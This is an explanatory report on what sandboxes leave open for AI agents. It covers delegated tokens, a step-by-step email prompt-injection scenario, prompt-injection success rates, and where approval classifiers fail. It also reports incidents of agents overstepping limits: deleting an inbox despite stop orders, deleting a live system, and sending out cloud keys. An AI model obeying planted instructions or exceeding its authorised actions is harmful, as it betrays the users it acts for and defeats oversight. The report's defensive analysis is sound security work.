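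The distinction helps engineers decide where to work, but it can do harm when a company uses it to decide which reports deserve attention. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour, saying that it concerned the model's safety and was outside the scope of the security programme. Five days later it said this had been a mistake, but the gap was still open when Cowork appeared, less than three months after the report. Cursor took three days to fix the flaw that Mascellino describes, but closed the report as merely "informative". A customer who judged Cursor by its list of acknowledged security flaws might never have learned of this one.

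The person whose loan estimate ends up in a stranger's account suffers the same harm whether the VM failed or the filter had the wrong rule. Users also have no practical way to find out which component was at fault. Tuttle, whose company sells sandboxes, agrees, writing that a sandbox has to account for every way code can communicate, whatever people call the failure.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that buyers ask what the agent can write, which programs outside the sandbox will trust what it writes, which local services it can reach, and which commands it can run without approval. Knowing which hypervisor a vendor uses doesn't answer most of these questions.

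## What risks remain once the agent acts in the user's name?

An agent that answers mail or updates customer records does so on other companies' servers. The user gives it delegated authority, the power to act in the user's name, through an account, a password or an access token (a string of characters that a service accepts instead of a password). Once a service accepts the token, only that service's own rules limit what the agent does there, and they often let it do whatever the user could.

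### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into a working program, and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare let the compiler write to a system folder so that it could save statistics about its own use. The same folder held the billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the debugging output file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

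Nobody had broken through a barrier, and the code that wrote the output was correct. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, with no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. A confused deputy is a program, like this one, that someone else induces to use its legitimate power for their own purposes.

The obvious fixes had problems. Tymshare could have changed the compiler to refuse the billing file, but the folder held other sensitive files and would gain more. It could have blocked debugging output to the whole folder, but some people had good reasons to write there. Tymshare did add a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability identifies a file and gives permission to use it, so a customer would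 give the compiler a capability for the output file but would have none to give for the billing records.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells security software, predicts that AI agents will create many more confused deputies, programs tricked into misusing their authority. An agent may also be easier to trick than the compiler in the original example, which accepted instructions only through the customer's command and so was not vulnerable to prompt injection.

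A sandbox cannot distinguish, from outside the agent, between actions the user wanted and actions a stranger requested. Whether the agent is forwarding a hotel booking to a friend at the user's request or forwarding something else to a stranger who asked for it in a message, it sends the same kind of request to the same mail server with the same token. A filter could inspect the recipient and the text, but neither shows whether the user wanted the message sent.

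### An email agent in a perfect sandbox

Suppose Maria lets an agent handle her email. The agent runs in a flawless VM that can reach only the mail service and the model, and it has a token to read and send her mail.

1. A stranger writes to Maria's address, asking her assistant to forward any password-reset messages to an outside address.
2. The stranger visits an online shop where Maria has an account, enters her email address and clicks "forgot password".
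3. The shop emails Maria a reset link. The agent reads it and, following the stranger's message, forwards it.
4. The stranger opens the link, sets a new password and takes over the account.

The agent never broke out of the VM. It contacted only the mail service, which received a valid token and a request that the token permitted. The shop received a genuine link. If the shop also asks for a code from Maria's phone, the account may stay safe, but the agent could also read a code sent by email.

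*Agentic Email* (2026) quotes a similar example from Simon Willison, in which the stranger also asks the agent to delete the reset messages from the inbox. The article reported no known major attack of this kind as of February, although "some very senior and powerful people" were already connecting agents to their mail. The example therefore shows what the permissions allow, but not how often such attacks happen.

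Maria could replace the token with one that only lets the agent read mail. The mail service would then block the agent from forwarding the link. But the agent could still read the link, so this works only if it has no other way to use the link or send it out. An agent that could also browse the web might open the link itself. *Agentic Email* describes someone who prevents this too by giving the agent read-only access and no internet connection, which removes one of three abilities that are dangerous in combination. The agent writes its suggested replies to a plain text file for a person to review.

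But Maria then has to send every reply herself, and the agent can't archive a newsletter or accept a meeting. A stranger's message can still affect what the agent tells her. For example, it might lead the agent to leave a warning from her bank out of its summary.

An agent that can save drafts but not send them is more convenient. If the mail service has no separate permission for drafts, a program outside the sandbox has to hold the real token and block sending. The stranger's request now produces a draft addressed to somebody Maria doesn't know, and her account is safe unless she sends it without looking. Checking 40 drafts a day at 20 seconds each takes about 13 minutes, which could be much of the time the agent saved her on short replies. Permission to write drafts also creates a new danger, because the agent could change a draft Maria wrote herself. If it replaced the bank account number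 in an invoice, she might not reread the invoice before sending it.

| The agent's access to mail | Does the stranger get the link? | What Maria has to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and send | Yes | Nothing | Anything that sending a message in her name can do |
| Read only, with no other way out | No | Send every reply herself | False or incomplete summaries |
| Read and save drafts | Only if Maria sends the draft | Check and send each draft | Careless approval, changes to her own drafts |

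### Two accidents and a staged attack

In February 2026 OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, with no attacker involved, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. According to Yue's explanation, which Willison reproduces, the same request had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the agent had to compact its context, replacing the earlier conversation with a shorter version, and it lost the instruction to wait. Yue sent several messages from a phone telling it to stop, but it carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer.

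The instruction to wait existed only as text in the agent's context. A read-only token would have protected the inbox even after the agent lost that text, and the agent could still have suggested what to delete. The commands in Yue's screenshots appear to come from gogcli, a tool that connects agents to Google accounts. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes how users choose gogcli's permissions when they set it up. A stronger VM would not have helped as long as the agent could delete mail on Google's servers.

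An outage at Amazon also involved more authority than the task needed, but the company and the press disagree about the agent's role in it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report in which four people familiar with the matter linked a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption and blames "misconfigured access controls". It says the interruption was limited to one of 39 regions and to Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud services, and that no customer asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role (a set of permissions) broader than expected, and that Kiro by default asks before taking any action.

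In a more detailed account from Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, Kiro had a small bug to fix, had the engineer's full access and deleted the system without a confirmation prompt. Amazon's account does not confirm these details, and if there was no prompt, Kiro was not running with its default settings.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage with any tool. But an excessive permission is more dangerous when given to an agent if the agent uses powers that a person would have left alone. An engineer who could delete a live service would probably hesitate to do it for a small repair. Either way, the permission was valid, so Amazon's network and servers had no basis for blocking the request. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones that customers use. This limits the authority to act on those systems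 but doesn't change the agent's sandbox.

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, also in February 2026, the harmful instruction came from the user. A researcher playing the attacker emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. Most of the prompt looked like routine setup, but it included an instruction to read the employee's keys to Amazon's cloud services and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it, and when Anthropic tried the prompt another 25 times, Claude sent out the keys 24 times.

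Claude had little reason to be suspicious, since the order came from the person it is supposed to obey. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same with that script. The result applies to a single prompt, and with only 25 tries the true rate could be as low as about 80%. An attacker would also have to deceive an employee first, which took only one email here.

A sandbox could have prevented this theft by blocking access to the folder that held the keys or to the outside address. Claude didn't need access to either for the job the employee thought it was doing. A sandbox couldn't protect Maria in the same way, because her agent has to read her mail and send replies to do its job.

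### Narrower and shorter-lived tokens

If the user can't rely on the agent to use its authority well, one remedy is to give it less. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards institute NIST, criticises the common practice of giving agents fixed keys that give access to a whole service and work for anybody who has a copy. It recommends tokens that expire soon and permit only a narrow set of actions at one service. A newer technique ties the token to a secret cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

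A short token lifetime mainly helps against theft. If a thief copies a one-hour token at a random moment, the thief has half an hour on average to use it, compared with six months for a one-year token. A short lifetime would not have saved Maria's account, because the agent needs only seconds to forward a link and does it while its token is valid.

It also helps if the user can revoke the agent's token without changing their own passwords. Each Cowork session has a token with reduced permissions, which Anthropic says can be revoked separately from the user's. Revocation takes effect at the service, so it works even if the agent ignores the user's messages. Yue might have been able to stop the deletions by revoking the agent's token from a phone, though only after noticing them.

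A token can be only as narrow as the service allows. NIST notes that broad permissions remain common, and that newer standards let a program request more specific ones. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST in March that the systems for such detailed control were "still maturing". It warned of a gap between what people and agents expect from these systems and what companies have installed.

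If Maria asks the agent to answer a message from Anna, her mail program could use Hardy's capabilities to issue a token that permits one reply to Anna and nothing else. The stranger's request would fail because the agent couldn't write to the stranger. The method works less well if Maria asks the agent to deal with her whole inbox, since nobody can list the right recipients in advance. If the agent requests each permission as it goes, planted text can lead it to request the wrong one.

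Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise the same difficulty in a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

### Keys outside the sandbox

Agents are bad at keeping passwords and keys secret. In tests published in April 2026, Kirk and Daly asked an OpenClaw agent to fill in an enquiry form on the website of an invented pie business. It entered all its stored passwords and keys in the email address field, although nobody had asked for them. That agent ran on a small model without the usual safeguards. Agents running on Claude often recognised suspicious requests, but in another test an agent gave out a token for a Gmail account and immediately warned that doing so was unsafe. Kirk and Daly work for Okta, which sells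 identity products and so benefits from such findings, but the results support Anthropic's case for keeping passwords out of the sandbox.

The agent's secrets can also leak without the model doing anything. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. Through a misconfigured page, an outsider could read every password and key the agent used, and then write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name.

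Sandboxes such as GitHub's and Docker's therefore keep the real keys outside, in a proxy. This protects the keys from theft but not from misuse, because the proxy adds the key to any request for an approved destination, regardless of who prompted it. With this setup, Maria's agent would never have seen her token, but the reset link would still have gone to the stranger.

Docker argues that its product would have contained the Kiro failure. In its replay of the incident, the engineer supplies a read-only key and approves only the address for cost data. Those two restrictions could have prevented the deletion, but the read-only key would have been enough by itself. Docker's instructions rely on Amazon's permission system to make the key read-only. If the repair had required changes to the live service, the engineer would have had to supply a more powerful key, and the risk of deletion would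 have returned.

### Whether the agent should have its own identity

An agent can use its user's account or have one of its own. Using the user's account is simpler and works with services that have no special support for agents. It also keeps the agent from seeing anything the user isn't allowed to see.

When an agent acts through the user's account, services can't tell the two apart. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of an agent that exports a customer list at 2 a.m. because of a prompt injection. The company's security system records this as a legitimate export by an employee. If the agent had a separate account, the log would show that the agent did it, and the company could suspend the agent without locking out the employee.

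The agent could also have fewer permissions than its user. In *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, Alpert (2025) recommends this for companies, having found no good way to give an agent the rest of a laptop while blocking its access to the password manager and the bank account.

But a separate account can also have too much power. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a purchasing agent whose developers, short of time, gave it an existing account with broad permissions. It places orders that break company rules and changes suppliers' bank details. The agent isn't using an employee's account, but this doesn't help because nobody has reduced the permissions.

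If an agent serves a whole company under its own account, that account needs access to everything any employee might need from it. An intern could then ask for salary data that the agent is allowed to read but the intern is not. Tymshare's compiler had the same problem, because a customer could get it to use permissions that the customer lacked. If the agent used the intern's account instead, the salary system would deny the request.

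A token can also carry both identities. OAuth, the usual standard for giving one program access to an account at another, has had an extension since 2020 that names both the person who delegated the authority and the program using it. A service can then allow only what both of them may do:

allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

Under this rule, the intern doesn't get the salary data because the intern has no right to it. An agent without permission to delete mail can't empty its user's inbox, even if the user has that permission. The service has to apply the rule itself, since the token only supplies the two names. According to Darinor, the OpenID Foundation argued in October 2025 that delegation should replace impersonation, but most agent software still impersonates its user.

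Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, decides separately for each tool whose authority the agent uses. The agent uses the employee's authority for one kind of query and its own identity for a company database, while another program sends the email after approval. Anthropic also suspects that the answer is a blend of the two identities. A blend seems better for companies because it keeps the user's limits and still leaves a record of the agent. It would not have helped Maria much, because a token that named both her and her agent would still have let the agent forward the link. She would only have been able to see more easily afterwards what had happened.

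### How far NIST has got

NIST has not settled the question, but its position is close to the combined approach. In February 2026, a concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents, using commercially available products. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. In the August post, NIST wrote that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the person or system that operates them.

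In September NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Jadhav's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (2026) describes them as advice to agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. A second post on agent identity, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October. In November the demonstration was still only planned. NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, had posted a summary of the responses on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and was inviting further comments with no deadline.

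In September, Nvidia presented a platform that limits what a running agent can do and also controls its identity and authority (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*).

The NIST project focuses on agents inside companies, where administrators control both the agents and the systems they use. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources and may cover private individuals' agents later. NIST considers the consumer side harder because an online shop may be unable to tell an agent from the customer who gave it a password. FIDO, an industry group that develops login standards, is in the early stages of work on credentials that tie agents to their users. For now, somebody like Maria depends on whatever permissions her mail service offers.

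### What is still poorly known

Companies usually approve an agent's permissions one at a time, but the agent can combine them. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs of tools and 1,140 groups of three, and hardly any company will review them all. An agent that can read both staff calendars and travel bookings might work out that the company is about to buy a competitor, although neither source reveals this alone. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of combined data, and whether the user who asked for it is allowed to see it. The general danger is familiar from other software, but nobody has listed the particular combinations that could do harm. We therefore know only some of the kinds that exist, and we don't know how often they occur.

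A remote tool can become dangerous by changing after it has been approved, but how often this happens is unknown. A company can inspect a local tool and keep using the same version, but it has no such control over a remote one. Anthropic keeps reviewing the connectors in its own directory and advises people to try any others on fake data first. A tool that turns malicious later would still pass that trial.

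Trust between agents is harder to classify, but one form of it has already caused damage. In January 2026 an attacker planted an instruction in a problem report about Cline, a coding assistant whose makers used an AI agent to sort such reports. According to Krebs on Security, the attacker then got a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. The security firm grith.ai compared this to a confused deputy, because developers had authorised Cline and ended up with a second agent they had never chosen.

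Ideally, an agent that passes work to another would pass on only part of its authority. Standards for this are in development, but Darinor says nobody yet enforces such limits along a whole chain of agents. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* includes such chains among its use cases, along with agents that act for several users at once.

Agents can also influence one another through connections nobody planned. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in an internal chat. Somebody then pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat, and the staff added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Engineers understand how one agent can pass planted instructions to another, but they don't yet know all the kinds of failure that large groups of agents could produce. At OpenAI, for example, separate test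 agents shared passwords through a package service, which few people there would have expected.

The weakness of logs, by contrast, is well understood. When an agent uses the user's token, the service records the user, even if the agent made the decision. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove later who authorised an action. An employee may get the blame for something an agent did, or may blame the agent for their own act, and the log doesn't show which of them was responsible. Nobody knows how often this happens. It also makes the other dangers harder to count, because some misuse by agents will be recorded under the names of staff.

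## Can human approval and safer models cover what the sandbox leaves open?

A sandbox can't distinguish an email the user wanted from one a stranger asked for. A person who reviews emails before they go out can often catch the stranger's, and a well-trained model may refuse to write it. Anthropic's published test results give a rough idea of how much each safeguard helps.

### Why people approve almost everything

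Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but made it ask for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users accepted about 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Anthropic also found that the more requests users saw, the less attention they paid to each, which engineers call approval fatigue.

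Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To see what people do with a dangerous one, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful in their own projects.

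A sandbox reduces fatigue by making approval requests rarer. With 84% fewer requests, the user may never get as tired as the testers did. But even early in a session, the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fewer requests alone won't make approval reliable.

People seem to think harder about larger requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but people do at least read the plans.

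A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests. About half of Claude Code's command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance. These rules often cover programs such as Python, which can do almost anything once running.

Approval also requires someone who understands the request. Anthropic gives the example of a one-line command that finds and deletes every temporary file in a folder. Most developers can read that command and decide whether the folder matters, but an office worker probably can't.

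An office worker may be the better judge of whether an invoice should go to a particular customer. Maria would probably notice a password-reset link addressed to someone she doesn't know, if she read the draft. Approval therefore works best for a few actions that users can judge from their own knowledge.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Watching the agent and interrupting it is less tiring than approving each action, but it only works if the user notices the problem in time and the agent stops. OpenClaw didn't stop when Summer Yue told it to.

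### Letting a model approve

Anthropic's response to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. One component scans web pages, files and other material for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. A classifier checks actions such as shell commands before they run, though the agent can read files and edit the project without this check. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

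The classifier can catch some things that a network filter can't. When an agent sends code to an approved site such as github.com, auto mode checks whether the destination is public or private. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

The share of dangerous actions that auto mode misses varies enormously from test to test.

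| What auto mode had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real "overeager" actions at Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | 7% |
| Dangerous actions in an outside test of server administration | 81% |

An overeager action is an agent's attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. Only 52 were tested, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions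 by Anthropic's staff.

The 81% comes from a test of 128 scenarios, which BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises. The testers varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage could follow. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 dangerous actions and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. More than a third of actions never reached the classifier, and it missed 70% of the dangerous actions that did reach it. A model labelled the actions, with some human checking, so part of the gap between this 81% and Anthropic's 17% may come from different ideas of what counts as dangerous. Still, the 17% may not apply to a company's own servers.

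Auto mode did far better than the paid testers, blocking 89% of the same commands. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Even so, auto mode is probably an improvement for someone who approves requests without reading them. Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

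Willison remains unconvinced by safeguards that rely on AI, because they don't behave the same way every time, and prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and connections. He also pointed out that auto mode by default let the agent install the packages a project lists, so it would not have stopped an attack through a poisoned package. Auto mode's classifier does examine the agent's own code before it runs, but if the classifier misjudges that code, only the sandbox limits what the code can do.

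### How often prompt injection still works

Models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues cited earlier research in which even advanced models failed about 85% of the time. By spring 2026, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time in a test by the security company Gray Swan.

If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The measured figure for adaptive attackers was lower, at 5% to 6%, but the 0.1% is rounded, so this difference alone may not mean much. The gap is clearer for an older model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, 4.7% of single attacks succeeded against that model. At that rate, independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once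 in 100 tries, but the measured figure was 63%. Attacks seem to fail nearly every time in some cases and succeed early in others. The risk from a persistent attacker therefore can't be calculated from a single-attempt rate and has to be measured with repeated attacks.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |
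| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Gray Swan | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding with an adaptive attacker | 7.03% | Not given |

These tests differ, so the table isn't a ranking. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.7 and unlikely to be 70 times easier to fool. The results VentureBeat reported for Opus 4.6 vary widely with what the agent is doing. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced that model's 78.6% result only to 57.1%. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports a larger relative improvement, from 7.03% to 2.09%.

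The next models did better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, matched or beat Opus 5 in every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

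A model that resists instructions from strangers may still comply with malicious requests from its user. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. But Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model is much less likely than other recent models to exceed its limits or do something that is hard to undo.

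Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection in finished products. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5.83% of attempts in Codex's automatic review mode and 19.03% with full access. OpenAI has since updated the review mode, which could change the result.

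The testers developed these attacks against Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to the newer models, although a determined attacker would. The test also provides little evidence of how well auto mode stops attacks, because even without it, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts.

### When two safeguards multiply

Suppose automatic approval misses 17% of dangerous actions and a network rule misses 5%. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.85% of the actions, or about one in 118. But if every action that gets past the network rule also fools the classifier, 5% get through, and the classifier has added nothing. In general:

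P(both miss) = P(classifier misses) × P(network rule misses, given that the classifier missed)

There is little evidence about how independent such failures are in practice, but the study of paid testers offers some. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If people's failures were unrelated to the classifier's, the testers should have caught about 16 of these, but they caught 6.

| Who reviews the command | Dangerous commands missed |
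|---|---|
| Testers alone | 86.4% |
| Auto mode alone | 11.0% |
| Both, if their failures were independent | 9.5% |
| Both, as measured | 10.4% |

Adding a tester to auto mode would therefore have caught only six more commands out of 1,053. People also tended to miss the commands that the classifier missed. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few hard-to-recognise commands could explain much of the overlap. A careful expert might catch more than the testers did.

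Two checks can miss more together than one does alone if an action is blocked only when both object. Auto mode's classifier works this way. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower check reconsiders them. In Anthropic's tests, the fast filter alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower check raised the misses to 17% and cut the wrongful blocks to 0.4%. The slower check makes the product much more pleasant to use, but it doesn't add protection.

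Designers can make it less likely that the same trick defeats two safeguards. The classifier in auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read, so the agent can't argue for a bad action and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. Anthropic argues that an attacker would find it much harder to get past both the classifier and the scan for planted instructions than past either one. That is plausible, but the company doesn't report how often both fail. Models trained by the same company may also share weaknesses.

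A sandbox and a classifier differ from each other more than two models do. A firewall doesn't process the meaning of a request, so no argument in the text can open a blocked address. Multiplying their failure rates therefore makes more sense than it does for two models, at least for actions the sandbox can block.

However, a sandbox's miss rate is 100% for many of the dangers it leaves open. Maria's sandbox, for example, will never stop her agent from forwarding a reset link. If the classifier misses 17% of such actions, the two together also miss 17%. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, by contrast, only the sandbox could have helped.

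### Removing the danger instead of detecting it

Another approach is to assume that prompt injection will sometimes succeed and to limit the damage it can do. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker who plants text where the agent will read it can trick it into sending out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

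Each of the three is useful, so removing one has a cost:

- **Private data:** An agent can work on a public project in a throwaway VM that holds no passwords. It can't help with the user's mail or a company's internal code.
- **Untrusted content:** An agent can work only on files that the user wrote. It can't read web pages, unfamiliar packages or messages from strangers.
- **External communication:** An agent can read confidential files without a network connection. Somebody else has to send its results.

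Willison recommends using a sandbox to cut off external communication, but warns that networks are much harder to control than files, as the upload from Claude Cowork later showed. He runs many coding agents on other people's computers and mostly on open-source code, so there is little private data to steal.

The trifecta describes theft, but an attacker may also want to destroy something. An agent that reads a malicious web page could delete the user's files without sending anything out. Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, widens the trifecta's third ability to cover this. Under the rule, an agent may have no more than two of the following in a session: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the power to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent.

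Maria's mail agent needs all three abilities, so under the rule she has to go back to approving drafts. An agent with only two of the abilities can still do harm. For example, one that reads strangers' messages and posts in public could spread a false story without seeing private data.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, separates instructions from untrusted data within a single task. Suppose Maria asks her agent to send Anna the meeting time from Ben's latest email.

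1. One model reads only Maria's request and writes a short program: find Ben's latest email, extract the meeting time, send it to Anna.
2. Another model reads Ben's email and extracts the time. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks fixed rules about which data may go to whom.

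If Ben's email contains an instruction to forward Maria's password-reset messages, nothing happens, because the model that reads the email can only return a meeting time. The attacker could still supply a false time, and Anna would receive it. CaMeL controls what the agent does with untrusted data but can't verify that the data is true.

This protection reduces the number of tasks the agent can complete. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the researchers reported that CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. That is a loss of about one in 12 of the tasks the unprotected agent could do. The loss may be worthwhile for a bank, but probably not for a programmer who only wants help with a public website.

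Zhang and colleagues' design also separates the user's data from the agent that deals with outsiders. A filter converts outside material into a fixed format before the agent receives it, and checks everything the agent sends. Another part of the system learns which personal details each task needs, but it can't change the filter's fixed rules, so they still apply if it learns something wrong. When it's unclear whether to release a detail, the system may ask the user, so some approval requests remain.

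All of these designs work best when the user can say in advance what should happen. "Send Anna the meeting time" fits easily into a fixed program, but "deal with my inbox" doesn't, because the right action depends on what strangers have written. For a request like that, Maria has to give the agent narrower jobs, check its messages before they are sent, or trust the model to recognise a message written to deceive it.

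## Are the remaining risks realistic or only theoretical?

A "realistic" risk can mean at least four things. The harm may be possible in principle, because nothing in the design prevents it. Researchers may have shown it in a test. It may have happened outside a test, through an attack or an accident. Or it may cause losses at a known rate, as car theft does, so an insurer could price it. Two people can accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether a risk is realistic, if one wants a demonstration and the other wants a record of insurance claims.

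### How far the evidence goes

None of the main risks that a sandbox leaves open has a known loss rate, because there are no good public figures on how many agents are in use, how often they cause harm or what the harm costs.

Tests are much more common. *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a test at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed users' policies and lifted spending caps. A cap enforced by the user's bank would presumably have held. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that each broke agents in a different way within ten days in July, one of them by poisoning an agent's memory.

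Other risks are still mostly theoretical. In *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think*, Alderson worries that the logs coding agents keep may become an easy place to steal passwords. Users paste passwords into a session by accident, and the agent reads others while it looks for a bug. Alderson does not report any thefts of this kind.

| Risk | Strongest evidence so far | Example |
|---|---|---|
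| A thief finds passwords in an agent's logs | Possible in principle | Alderson's warning |
| An agent breaks out of a VM | Shown in a test | The Trail of Bits trial |
| An attacker steals files through an approved address | Shown in a test | The upload from Claude Cowork |
| A program outside the sandbox runs what the agent wrote | Shown in a test | Pillar Security's findings |
| Planted instructions return from an agent's memory | Shown in a test | One of the four July attacks |
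| An agent attacks outside systems unasked | Happened, during hacking tests | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| An agent destroys data that it has permission to delete | Happened in ordinary use | Summer Yue's inbox |
| An attacker reaches ordinary users through an agent | Happened in ordinary use | The Cline release |

The break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026 are hard to classify as realistic or theoretical. The victims were real and had not consented, but the agents were taking hacking tests that no ordinary user would set.

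Agents find ways around obstacles in everyday work too. In August 2026 Willison asked Claude to test a new sandbox product. Claude's cloud environment couldn't run the product, so Claude wrote a temporary job for GitHub's servers, ran the tests there and planned to remove the job afterwards. Willison called this creative, and Claude had used only access it already had. A company that had told its agents not to start such jobs, but had not blocked them, might have objected.

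### Planted instructions on the live web

Two studies have looked for prompt injection on ordinary websites. One of them, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026), searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. After removing the many pages that only discuss prompt injection, it found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. Searches with two other tools raised the total to 15,387.

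| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the AI produce nonsense | 8,469 |
| Stop it from reusing personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Make it run a destructive or similar command | 157 |
| Obtain secrets or the AI's own instructions | 13 |

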